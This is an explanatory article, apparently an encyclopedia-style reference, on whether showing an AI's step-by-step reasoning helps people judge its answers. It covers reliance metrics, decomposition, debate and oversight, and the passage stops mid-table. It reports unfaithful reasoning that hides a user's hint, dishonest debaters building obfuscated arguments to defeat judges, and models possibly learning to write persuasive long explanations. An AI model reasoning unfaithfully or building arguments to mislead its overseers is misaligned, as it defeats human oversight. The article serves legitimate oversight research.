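# Does showing an AI's step-by-step reasoning help people judge its answers?

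## What is decomposed reasoning, and how do we measure whether showing it helps?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write out intermediate steps as well as an answer. Displayed reasoning is any steps, subanswers or explanation that a person sees with an AI answer. The evaluator is the person who then decides whether to accept the answer, such as a student with a physics problem or a contractor who grades a model's work for an AI company. Displayed reasoning could help evaluators catch mistakes, but it could also just make them more willing to agree, and these two effects can look much the same in an experiment's headline figure.

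Take the question "Who lived longer, Mozart or Schubert?" Mozart lived from 1756 to 1791 and Schubert from 1797 to 1828, so the right answer is Mozart, at 35 against 31. Suppose an AI system gets one of the four dates wrong, puts Mozart's death in 1781, and answers "Schubert". An evaluator could meet that answer in any of these forms:

| Form | What the evaluator reads |
|---|---|
| Bare answer | Schubert. |
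| Chain of thought | Mozart was born in 1756 and died in 1781, which makes him 25 at his death. Schubert was born in 1797 and died in 1828, at 31. So Schubert lived longer. |
| Subquestions with subanswers | When was Mozart born? 1756. When did Mozart die? 1781. When was Schubert born? 1797. When did Schubert die? 1828. Answer: Schubert. |

In the answer-only condition, which experimenters use for comparison, people see just the answer. A chain of thought is a single sequence of reasoning steps before the answer. The last row shows a decomposition, which splits the question into subquestions and combines the subanswers into the final answer. If dating Mozart's death required its own subquestions, the decomposition would be a subquestion tree.

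The chain of thought and the decomposition contain the same four dates and the same mistake, so any difference between them is in how quickly an evaluator finds something to test. The time and effort of checking is called the verification cost, and here it is low for anyone with an encyclopedia. An evaluator who points to 1781 has achieved error localisation, which means identifying where the error is, not just sensing that there is one. If all four dates had been right, reporting an error would have been a false alarm. Someone who has no encyclopedia and doesn't remember the dates sees no sign of the mistake, because all four dates are stated confidently and the subtraction is correct.

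### Two ways to split a question

Decomposition can mean two different procedures, which *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compares directly. The procedures differ in the context, which is the text a model can see while it writes. In chain-of-thought decomposition, the model works in a single context and answers each subquestion before writing the next, so it can always see the original question and all the earlier subanswers.

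In factored decomposition, the model first breaks the original question into a list of subquestions. It sees the original question whenever it writes or revises this list, but it answers each subquestion in a separate context that leaves out the original question and the other subquestions. If a subquestion depends on an earlier subanswer, the model copies that subanswer into the subquestion before answering it. The rounds continue until the model signals that it has enough information. It then reads the original question alongside all the subquestions and subanswers and gives a final answer.

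One example in the paper asks whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore. Both procedures produce the same two lines, 1996 for The Shins and 2004 for Paramore, so a reader could not tell which procedure was used. But under factored decomposition, the model answered when Paramore formed in a context that did not mention The Shins or suggest that the date would be used in a comparison.

This isolation was meant to improve faithfulness, the degree to which the displayed steps reflect the reasoning that produced the answer. Nobody can observe that reasoning directly, so the researchers tested faithfulness indirectly, using 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four sets. In one test, they planted a mistake in a step, had the model continue from there, and counted how often the final answer changed. In another, they added a remark in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and measured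 how far accuracy fell.

| Method | Accuracy | Final answer changes after a planted mistake | Accuracy lost when the user suggests a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 9.6% | 21.3 points |
| Chain-of-thought decomposition (one context) | 85.6% | 28.7% | 29.1 points |
| Factored decomposition (separate contexts) | 81.8% | 33.6% | 9.2 points |

The last column gives the clearest evidence here that the displayed steps may not be what produced the answer. The user's remark lowered chain-of-thought accuracy by 21.3 points, yet the researchers never saw the remark mentioned in the model's reasoning. Anyone reading those steps would have found an argument for a wrong answer that omitted its real cause. Decomposition within one context did even worse on this test, so the question-and-answer format gave no protection by itself, though using separate contexts gave some.

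Even if the steps don't reflect how the model reached its answer, the answer is right when every step is true and the steps together entail it. For example, four correct dates are enough to settle the Mozart question. Faithfulness matters when the steps leave gaps that the reader has to take on trust, or when the reader finds a faulty step and wants to know whether the answer is wrong too. In a chain of thought, the planted mistake changed fewer than one answer in ten, so reasoning with a faulty step can easily still end in a correct answer. The planted mistake changed more answers in a factored decomposition, though most still stayed the same.

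The separate contexts reduced accuracy. Factored decomposition scored about four points lower than chain of thought and only about two points higher than a prompt with worked examples and no reasoning (79.7%). Some subquestions made no sense on their own, and occasionally the subanswers supported more than one of the choices. The study also used a single model, from the same base as Claude 1.3, and no human readers, so it did not test whether people judge answers better with one format than with another.

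### What overseers hoped for, and what products show

Much of the interest in visible steps comes from a problem of oversight. As models take on longer programming and research tasks, fewer people can judge the finished product as a whole. Radhakrishnan and colleagues hope visible steps will help because, they argue, the process behind an output is often easier to evaluate than the output. They connect their work to the factored cognition hypothesis, presented by Stuhlmüller in 2018, which holds that tasks can be broken down into small and mostly independent subtasks. If so, a person who could never audit a whole report might still check a date or a sum in it, and confidence in the parts might add up to confidence in the whole. But somebody also has to check that the parts belong together and that none is missing.

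A reasoning model writes intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before its answer. Products mostly show users something other than the trace as written. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) describes three kinds of display that users now see: the raw trace, a summary of it, and a justification that a model writes after the answer.

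The large companies provide summaries of the reasoning, at least in the interfaces they offer to developers. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a 2026 guide to its Claude models, says that no setting returns the raw chain of thought and that a different model from the one answering writes the summary. The newer models return the summary only if the developer asks for it. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning and supplies a summary on request, and Google provides "thought summaries" if the developer turns on a setting. The reasoning an app's users see therefore depends on the developer's settings.

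Raw traces are still available from some models that anyone can download and run, including DeepSeek R1, which Palod and colleagues used in their experiment, and OpenAI's gpt-oss. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* describes how developers can pass on the model's raw reasoning, and notes that the company's hosted models do not offer this.

So the reader of a summary is judging one model's account of another model's text. Anthropic says the summary preserves the key ideas, which may well be enough to follow the general argument but may not be enough to find a wrong date, because a summary can omit the line containing the error. Reading the raw trace does not remove the problem either. Palod and colleagues cite earlier work in which traces led to correct answers without having to make sense as prose, and they warn against reading a trace as a record of the model's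 computation.

### Acceptance and discrimination

Overreliance means accepting AI answers that are wrong, and underreliance means rejecting AI answers that are right. An evaluator can eliminate overreliance by rejecting every answer, or underreliance by accepting every answer, without judging whether any of them is right. The goal of showing reasoning is better discrimination, meaning how well an evaluator separates right answers from wrong ones, apart from how readily they accept answers in general.

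*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation. It distinguishes two losses, one from following the AI too often or too seldom and one from failing to tell when to follow it. Both are measured against a perfectly rational decision-maker doing the same task. Simpler measures miss the second loss. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) lists two of these measures, the agreement fraction (how often the final decision matches the AI's) and the switch fraction (how often a person who first disagreed switches to the AI's answer). Both fractions rise when people accept more advice, whether it is good or bad.

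*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) deals with this through a pair of measures that use a record of what people thought beforehand. Each person answers a question alone, sees the AI's advice, then answers again. The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. Schemmer and colleagues discard the four in which the person and the AI agree from the start. If someone says "Mozart", reads "Mozart" and repeats "Mozart", no observer can tell whether they relied on the AI or on themselves. If both start out wrong and the person ends up right, it is doubtful that "reliance" describes what happened.

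The remaining four combinations yield two ratios, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR). In the notation that *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces, with sums over all the questions *i*:

$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\sum_i \text{CAIR}_i}{\sum_i \text{CA}_i} \qquad\qquad \text{RSR} = \frac{\sum_i \text{CSR}_i}{\sum_i \text{IA}_i}$$

CA is 1 when the person's first answer is wrong and the AI's is right, and CAIR is 1 when the person then switches to the right answer. IA is 1 when the person's first answer is right and the AI's is wrong, and CSR is 1 when the person then keeps the right answer. All four are 0 otherwise. If someone starts wrong on 20 questions that the AI gets right and switches to the right answer on 15 of them, RAIR is 15/20, or 0.75. If the same person starts right on 10 questions that the AI gets wrong and keeps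 the right answer on 4, RSR is 4/10, or 0.40.

Neither ratio means much without the other, because a person who always switches scores 1 on RAIR and 0 on RSR, and a person who never switches scores the reverse. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports a trade-off between the two. Explanations that included examples gave a higher RAIR than explanations based only on the features of the case, by somewhere between 0.3% and 32.9%. They also gave a lower RSR than no explanation, by somewhere between 1.0% and 24.6%.

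Researchers still use the two ratios, for example in *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025), but there is no settled standard. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, finds only limited research on whether they are valid across domains. Its table of outcomes shows that they can classify the same outcome differently. When the person and the AI both start wrong but the final decision is right, one scheme classifies the outcome as appropriate reliance, another classifies it as "beneficial under-reliance", and the RAIR and RSR scheme has no entry for it.

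A more practical difficulty is that RAIR and RSR need an initial answer. Oversight matters most for work that the evaluator could not have done alone, and there an initial answer may be a guess, or may not exist. Many experiments therefore only ask people to accept or reject. For those, signal detection theory offers a measure called d′ ("d-prime"):

$$d' = z(\text{share of right answers accepted}) - z(\text{share of wrong answers accepted})$$

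The function z turns a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The model assumes that every answer leaves the evaluator with some impression of how sound it is. The impressions left by right and wrong answers form two overlapping bell curves, with right answers making a better impression on average, and the evaluator accepts any answer whose impression lies above a personal threshold. In the basic version of the model, both curves have the same spread, and d′ is the distance between their averages (*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, 2019). When d′ is 0, the evaluator cannot tell right answers from wrong ones.

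A separate quantity, the response bias *c*, measures the position of the threshold. It equals minus half the sum of the same two z values. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which applies the model to people taking advice from an AI, interprets a negative *c* as a general tendency to accept and a positive *c* as a tendency to reject. Showing reasoning could move the curves apart or move the threshold, but people's judgment improves only if the curves move apart.

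In small experiments, an evaluator may accept all of the right answers, which makes the share 1 and its z value infinite. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) uses a common correction, replacing a share of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n and a share of 0 with 0.5/n, where n is the number of trials. Four acceptances out of four become 0.875. With so few answers per person, the correction itself noticeably affects d′.

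### How accuracy can rise while discrimination falls

The share of correct judgments is not enough to tell whether a display helps, as an invented example shows. Evaluators judge 100 AI answers, 70 right and 30 wrong. One group sees the answers alone, a second sees them with display A, and a third sees them with display B. A judgment is correct when the evaluator accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one.

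| | Right answers accepted (of 70) | Wrong answers accepted (of 30) | Correct judgments (of 100) | d′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 56 | 18 | 68 | 0.59 | −0.55 |
| Display A | 63 | 24 | 69 | 0.44 | −1.06 |
| Display B | 60 | 12 | 78 | 1.32 | −0.41 |

Display B helps evaluators accept a few more right answers and a third fewer wrong ones, and d′ more than doubles. Display A also raises accuracy, by one point, so it would look like a small success if we measured only accuracy, but it lowers d′. Evaluators with display A accept seven more right answers and six more wrong ones, and their accuracy rises only because right answers are so much more common.

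Display A mainly lowers the threshold for accepting an answer. If d′ had stayed at 0.59 while acceptance of right answers rose to 90%, acceptance of wrong answers would have risen to about 76%, or 23 of the 30. The evaluators accepted 24. In a real experiment, a difference of one answer would be noise, and the sensible conclusion would be that display A made people more willing to accept answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones.

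If half of the answers are wrong and evaluators accept right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, they make 60 correct judgments in 100 without reasoning, accepting 80% of the right answers and rejecting 40% of the wrong ones. With display A they accept 90% and reject 20%, which makes 55. Display A now lowers accuracy by five points, whereas before it raised accuracy by one. Compared with the bare answer, it gains 10 percentage points on right answers and loses 20 on wrong ones, so it raises accuracy only where right answers outnumber wrong ones by more than two to one. Display B stays ahead, with about 73 correct judgments in 100.

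In the original 70–30 mix, somebody who accepted all 100 answers unread would score 70, beating both the answer-only group and the group with display A. This problem isn't specific to the invented numbers. *Beyond AI advice* finds in its model that taking more advice improves performance when the AI is more accurate than the person, and can hurt when the person is more accurate. Schemmer and colleagues point out that if nobody can detect the AI's errors, the best policy is to always follow the AI when it does better on average than the person, and never when it does worse. An evaluator can therefore score higher on accuracy by giving up on checking, which is a problem when accuracy is used to measure oversight.

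*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a pattern close to display A in practice. It tested natural-language explanations of AI advice and found that they raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the effect of explanations on how often people followed the advice did not measurably differ between correct and incorrect advice. People overrode incorrect advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference well within chance. The paper therefore warns against treating the gain as evidence that explanations help people tell good advice from bad. Its estimate is too imprecise to rule out that explanations modestly improve or worsen this ability.

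Experimenters can choose the mix of right and wrong answers so that an accurate AI doesn't hide the problem. Palod and colleagues gave each participant four right answers and four wrong ones, because with a nearly perfect AI even people who trust everything are usually right. They also report what they call false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. In the invented example it is 24% for the answer-only group (18 of 74) and 28% for display A (24 of 87). False trust is useful because it describes what an evaluator ends up with, but it too depends on the mix. If half of the answers were wrong, the same evaluators would have false-trust rates of 43% and 47%. A false-trust figure from an experiment where half the answers are wrong therefore doesn't apply to a product that is right nine times in ten.

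## When should splitting an answer into parts make it easier to check?

Decomposition should improve discrimination by turning one hard judgment into several easy ones. That argument rests on four premises:

- Each part costs less to check than the whole answer.
- Evaluators do check the parts.
- A flaw in the whole answer appears as a flaw in at least one part.
- The parts together cover the question.

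All four premises hold in the Mozart example for someone who has an encyclopedia and checks it. Many questions are less clear-cut, and the argument fails if any premise is false.

### When is checking cheaper than answering?

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations improve people's decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. In their main example, an AI system says that a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit. Someone who sees only that answer has to solve the maze to check it, but someone who also sees the route drawn in can follow the line and look for walls. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems, where finding a solution probably takes exponential time but checking a proposed one is quick. If the drawn route crosses a wall, the answer could still be right because another route may exist, and the evaluator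 has to solve the maze to find out.

The same kind of explanation can let people check the answer to one question but not another. A highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia is enough to confirm where Einstein was born. But highlighted praise for a film's special effects isn't enough to confirm that a review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible, as in Fok and Weld's example.

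Fok and Weld support their argument with a table of 29 results from earlier studies. In all five cases where the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, the person and AI together did better than either alone. That happened in only three of the other 24 cases, and in those three, people did just as well when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, after the outcomes had been published.

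In mathematics, checking a proposed solution to an equation takes less skill than solving it, because you can substitute the solution and see whether the equation balances. There is no similar shortcut for checking a proof. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026) gives the example of a student who can state the formal definition of a limit but can't use it, and so may struggle to check an AI-written argument that uses it. Splitting the proof into single lines would give the student less to read at a time, but checking each line would still require the skill they lack. The paper argues that AI is most useful for tasks that have no easy check, such as unfamiliar problems and research-level arguments.

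Some parts of an answer also take more effort to check than others. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification* (2026) makes this point about scientific papers, where a reader can check some things by skimming but others only by working through the argument's internal logic. An evaluator who checks the easy parts first may never get to the part that matters.

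### Do evaluators bother to check?

Experiments before 2022 had mostly found that explanations did not reduce overreliance, and some researchers blamed cognitive biases. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose that people instead weigh effort against benefits, often without noticing. They can engage with the task, which takes effort, or rely on the AI, which takes almost none but risks a mistake. An explanation should change this choice only if it makes checking the answer much easier, and in many earlier experiments the explanations didn't. For example, reading an AI's explanation of its answer to a comprehension question takes about as much effort as reading the passage.

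Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea in five studies with 731 people, using mazes with four possible exits, one of them correct. A simulated AI suggested the correct exit 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people had achieved in pilot studies.

In the first study, people saw either the suggested exit alone or the exit with a route highlighted on the maze. On easy mazes (10 by 10 squares), the highlighting made no measurable difference to overreliance, as predicted, since people could solve these mazes with little effort. On hard mazes (50 by 50), it reduced overreliance. The researchers had predicted a reduction on medium mazes (25 by 25) as well, but found no clear effect. In an exploratory analysis, accuracy on the hard mazes also rose, so people were not just rejecting more suggestions regardless of whether they were correct.

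A second study gave people the route in words ("left, up, right, up"). On medium and hard mazes, they overrelied on the AI more than people who saw the highlighting, and did no better than people who saw no explanation. The written route is the closest thing in these studies to a chain of thought. It contains every step, and each step is simple, but the reader has to trace the route on the maze to see whether any step goes through a wall.

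Overreliance fell further, to zero, when the highlighting made the error more obvious by turning blue after crossing a wall, though only 15 people saw this version. People also overrelied less when a correct maze earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent.

These experiments support the claim that people check more when checking takes little effort and is worthwhile. They could not test whether flaws appear in the parts, because the researchers gave every wrong suggestion a route that went through a wall. They also could not test coverage, because participants needed only a legal route to one exit.

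Outside the maze task, people often don't look closely at an AI's sources or explanations. *Show me the evidence* (2026) cites earlier studies in which only 10–28% of people clicked the links to an AI system's sources. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), the vast majority of participants did not read every explanation in detail, yet their accuracy rose from 65.5% before they saw the AI's suggestion to 72.3% afterwards. Better decisions with an AI therefore don't prove that people checked its reasoning.

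Making an answer easier to check may also save time without improving judgment. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people reviewing the work of an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer. They built an interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not change meaningfully.

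### How much can a partial check catch?

A simple model, which is this reference's own and comes from no study, shows what to expect from people who do check. An answer has *k* steps and is either wholly sound or has one flawed step that makes it wrong. An evaluator has time *T*, needs time *t* per step, and inspects *m* steps at random, where *m* is the smaller of *k* and *T/t*. When the evaluator inspects the flawed step, they notice the flaw with probability *p*. When they inspect a sound step, they wrongly flag it with probability *f*. Then:

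$$P(\text{flaw caught}) = \frac{m}{k}\,p \qquad\qquad P(\text{sound answer flagged}) = 1-(1-f)^m$$

Suppose an answer has 12 steps at 30 seconds each, with *p* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.03, and the evaluator rejects any answer in which they flag a step. They will sometimes reject a wrong answer because they flagged a sound step rather than the flawed one, so the table shows catching the flaw separately from rejecting the answer.

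| Time | Steps inspected | Flaw caught | Wrong answer rejected for any reason | Sound answer flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 6 of 12 | 40% | 50% | 17% | 0.96 |
| 6 minutes | 12 of 12 | 80% | 86% | 31% | 1.57 |

Doubling the checking time doubles the chance of catching the flaw and improves discrimination between sound and flawed answers, but it also nearly doubles the false alarms. If 90 answers in 100 are sound, someone who accepts them all unread judges 90 correctly. Checking each answer for three minutes lowers that to about 80, and six minutes lowers it to about 71. The score falls because a 3% chance of wrongly flagging each sound step adds up over 12 steps.

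An evaluator can reduce false alarms by rechecking each flagged step and rejecting the answer only if they flag the same step twice. Inspecting every step this way catches 64% of flaws and rejects about 1% of sound answers. These figures assume that the two checks are independent, which is optimistic because a person who misreads a step once may well misread it again. Still, an evaluator who sees only the answer has no particular step to recheck.

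Splitting an answer more finely does not help by itself. Suppose reading the whole answer takes time *R*, regardless of the number of steps *k*. An evaluator with time *T* inspects a share *T/R* of the answer, so the chance of catching the flaw is (*T/R*)*p*, which doesn't depend on *k*. With 24 steps at 15 seconds each, an evaluator with three minutes still has a 40% chance of catching the flaw, but the chance of a false alarm rises from 17% to 31% if *f* stays the same. To catch more flaws, the split has to make them easier to notice, reduce the total reading time, or help the evaluator choose where to look.

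Choosing where to look makes by far the biggest difference. If someone directs an evaluator to the flawed step, the evaluator has an 80% chance of catching the flaw in 30 seconds, whether the answer has 12 steps or 12,000. This is the idea behind AI debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018. One AI system defends an answer and another attacks it, and they narrow the dispute until a human can judge what remains. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate over a large piece of software that ends with a disagreement about which version of a library is installed. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

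### What if no single step is wrong?

The model assumes that a wrong answer contains a wrong step. But an answer can also be wrong because steps are missing, as in this decomposition of the Mozart question: "When did Mozart die? 1791. When did Schubert die? 1828. Answer: Schubert." Both subanswers are true, but the two subquestions about when the composers were born are missing. Spending more time on each step won't reveal this flaw, because the missing steps aren't there for the reader to inspect.

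Fok and Weld describe a maze with the same problem. It has three exits, and the question is which has the shortest route from the start. If the AI system draws a route to one exit, the evaluator can confirm that the route is legal but not that the routes to the other two exits are longer. They conjecture that drawing only one route would not help people, but drawing the shortest route to each exit would, though they did not test this.

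The parts of an answer can also be true and numerous enough but still fail to support the conclusion. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, ran debates on physics problems with human debaters and human judges. Some dishonest debaters made only correct claims that together gave a misleading impression. Their opponents had to pick one claim to dispute, but none of the claims was wrong. Barnes and Christiano solved this by adding a question to each round about which answer the claims favoured when taken together. A display of reasoning could include a similar step, but an evaluator can't check that step in isolation, unlike the other parts, and it gets harder as the number of parts grows.

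Small doubts about individual steps also add up. Barnes and Christiano laid out two honest physics arguments that were still incomplete at about 30 and more than 20 claims, and judges often needed to be at least 99% sure of an individual claim to side with the honest debater. If an argument depends on 30 independent claims, the chance that all of them are true is 74% when each is 99% likely, but 29% when each is 96% likely. A reader who finds every step "very likely" could mean either 99% or 96%.

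Finally, a bad split can replace a question with harder ones. Barnes and Christiano's example is RSA-2048, a very large product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number has factors without revealing what they are. A dishonest debater can deny this by picking a number X and claiming that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but anyone who could reliably tell which could also find the factors. No known method can do that in a practical amount of time.

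### What if nobody can find the flaw?

Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Both debaters know the argument is wrong, but neither knows where, so the honest one can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long and correct argument. In either case, the judge sees a complicated argument in which nearly every step is correct.

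Formal logic shows how to build such an argument. Suppose a debater has to defend a false claim F. They choose a claim A that has about a 50% chance of being true and assert both "A" and "A implies F". The mistake is in "A" if A is false and in "A implies F" if A is true, because a true claim can't imply a false one. The debater can then split each assertion into two in the same way, and exactly one assertion will still be false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions with one mistake among them. In six minutes, the evaluator in the model above would inspect 12 of them and have less than a 1% chance of catching the mistake.

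Barnes and Christiano say they could construct such arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. But they give examples rather than a success rate, and when a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the answer was "not systematically". Their work shows that people can build obfuscated arguments in ordinary language, but not how often an AI system would produce one or how often one would fool a fresh expert.

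One way around this problem is to write down the whole argument in a form that humans can check. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed debates in which the honest side can always win with a manageable amount of computation, even against an opponent that uses vastly more. But the written argument has to be complete. In the software example, the defender would have to document how and why every piece of the code works. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a complete argument can be far too long to produce, even when the AI system's own reasoning is short.

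Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues introduced prover-estimator debate in 2025. It still splits a claim into parts but no longer requires anyone to find the flaw. A prover breaks the claim into subclaims, and an estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a subclaim, says whether the estimate is too high, too low or about right, and breaks that subclaim down in turn. A human judges only the last claim. The prover earns a reward for correctly identifying the direction of the estimator's errors.

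Suppose the prover makes 12 subclaims, one of them false, and neither the prover nor the estimator can identify it. The estimator can assign each subclaim a 1 in 12 chance of being false. The subclaim the prover picks is probably true, in which case the estimate is off by only 1/12 and the prover's reward is very small. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator with computing power comparable to the prover's can keep a dishonest prover's average reward small.

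An honest prover can be sure of winning only with a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion isn't too sensitive to errors in its parts. If each subanswer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρε of being wrong, where ρ measures the instability. In the paper's example, the question is what most studies of a drug found, and two thirds of them found that it works. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn that majority, so ρ = 4. By the same definition, a conclusion that needs all of its 12 steps has ρ = 12. For an argument *d* levels deep, the theorem guarantees an honest prover a reward of 1/ρ^(d+1). At three levels, that is 1/256 for the drug question and 1/20,736 for the 12-step chain, so the chain gives a much weaker training signal.

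If only unstable arguments are available, the protocol rejects them even when they are correct, which avoids overreliance but can lead to underreliance. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), which presents a newer protocol, describes the same restriction to problems with sufficiently stable decompositions. The guarantees are purely mathematical, and a July 2026 revision corrected the definition of stability after the researchers found an error in the main theorem.

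Barnes doubts that the protocol solves her original problem. In a reply to *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), she wrote that it does not handle the examples from 2020. She said anyone could already reject every argument that looked obfuscated, but it was hard to do so without also rejecting honest arguments. She allowed that the honest debaters in her experiments may have used the wrong tactics, and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that stable arguments exist when there is enough such evidence. They leave open how often people can find it, and whether a human judge can tell if pieces of evidence are really independent.

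## Why might displayed steps make a wrong answer more convincing?

An evaluator who can't find a flaw still has to accept or reject the answer. If checking is too slow or too hard, they may judge the answer by how long the reasoning is, how easily it reads, or whether its parts seem to agree. Psychologists studied most of these cues long before AI systems displayed reasoning, so much of the evidence comes from people judging other things.

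### Length and ease of reading

According to the elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Petty and Cacioppo developed in the 1980s, people who are willing and able to think about a message weigh its arguments, while others rely on simple cues, such as how many arguments there are. In a 1984 experiment, Petty and Cacioppo varied both the number and the quality of the arguments. The number had more influence when the topic mattered little to the reader, and the quality had more influence when it mattered a lot. The model therefore predicts that extra steps, good or bad, make an answer more convincing to someone who isn't checking them.

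Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how the length of an AI's response affects people's confidence in its answer. Their 301 participants each saw 40 exam or trivia questions with a language model's response, and estimated the probability that its answer was right. The models wrote their explanations after choosing an answer, so the explanations were justifications rather than chains of thought.

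Steyvers and colleagues measured how well people told right answers from wrong ones using the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal probabilities, which participants didn't see, scored about 0.75 to 0.78.

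In a second experiment, participants saw responses of three lengths. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest responses gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". Participants became more confident with each increase in length, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for responses without reasons, and the statistical test gave moderate evidence of no difference. Both figures are probably low partly because the researchers varied how sure each response sounded, regardless of whether the answer was right.

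This is direct evidence that text can make people more likely to accept answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones, at least when they know little about the subject. When participants rejected the model's answer to an exam question and chose their own, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those same questions. Readers who could check the explanations might respond less to their length.

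Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training could make the problem worse. Companies train models partly on people's choices between responses, and people tend to prefer longer explanations. Models may therefore learn to write longer explanations, which readers mistake for a sign of accuracy.

People can also be more likely to believe a statement when it is easier to read. In a 1999 experiment by Reber and Schwarz, people more often judged a statement true when its colour contrasted more with the background. A list of short subanswers is usually easier to read than a dense paragraph, so it might also seem more credible. Any such effect would be the same for right and wrong subanswers, because "Mozart died in 1781" is as easy to read as the correct date, 1791.

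An explanation can also be easy to read because it leaves something out. The Mozart decomposition, for example, is shorter and easier to follow without the two birth dates. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) tested several kinds of explanation of a machine-learning model. With the explanations they found easiest, people understood the stated information well but had a poor understanding of what was left unstated.

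### The feeling of understanding

People often think they understand how something works until they have to explain it. Rozenblit and Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants first rated their understanding of 48 items, such as a zip or a can opener, on a seven-point scale. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items worked, answered a question that required this knowledge, and read an expert's explanation. Their ratings fell after they had tried to explain the items. Participants overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their understanding of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

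These participants had to produce explanations, whereas an evaluator reads one. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes a more comparable experiment by Chromik and colleagues, in which people who saw an AI system's explanations felt they understood the system but did poorly at predicting its decisions in new cases. *Irresponsible Counselors* argues that a neat chain of reasons can therefore discourage people from checking elsewhere, but does not test this itself.

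People may feel they understand something because they believe somebody else does. In an experiment in *You Understand, So I Understand*, participants rated their own understanding of scientific information at 3.11 on average when told that scientists understood it, and 2.70 when told that scientists did not. They also believed more strongly that what they had read about existed when told that scientists understood it (3.13 against 2.73). Orderly steps might have a similar effect by suggesting that the AI has worked the problem out.

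If the illusion of explanatory depth carries over to displayed subanswers, it should be stronger for an explanation of why a bridge collapsed than for a list of dates. Readers could test their understanding by covering the steps and trying to reconstruct them, much as Rozenblit and Keil's participants had to.

A feeling of understanding can also be justified. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) gave people questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with one of four kinds of AI support. Explanations by a language model received the highest ratings for clarity, understanding and trust, and people who saw them were right most often, 72.5% of the time, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only the AI's prediction and 60% for the AI alone. They also recovered from wrong predictions most often, but only 47.5% of the time.

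One possible reason is that an LSAT question, unlike a trivia question, contains everything needed to check an argument about it. The result is a reason not to treat an appealing explanation as a warning sign in itself, although Fernandes and colleagues (2026) also examine how appeal can accompany overestimation.

### Explanations with no content

In the 1970s, the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues had a researcher ask people at a library photocopier to let her go first. When she had only five pages to copy, 60% agreed if she gave no reason, and 94% agreed if she said she was in a rush. But 93% also agreed if she said "because I have to make copies", which added no information.

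Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, used a nutrition app to test how empty explanations affect trust. Thirty people used the app to choose meals for an imagined mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. Ten saw no explanations, ten saw real ones that described how the app used her details, and ten saw empty ones such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

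| Explanation | Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | Chose the recommended salad |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
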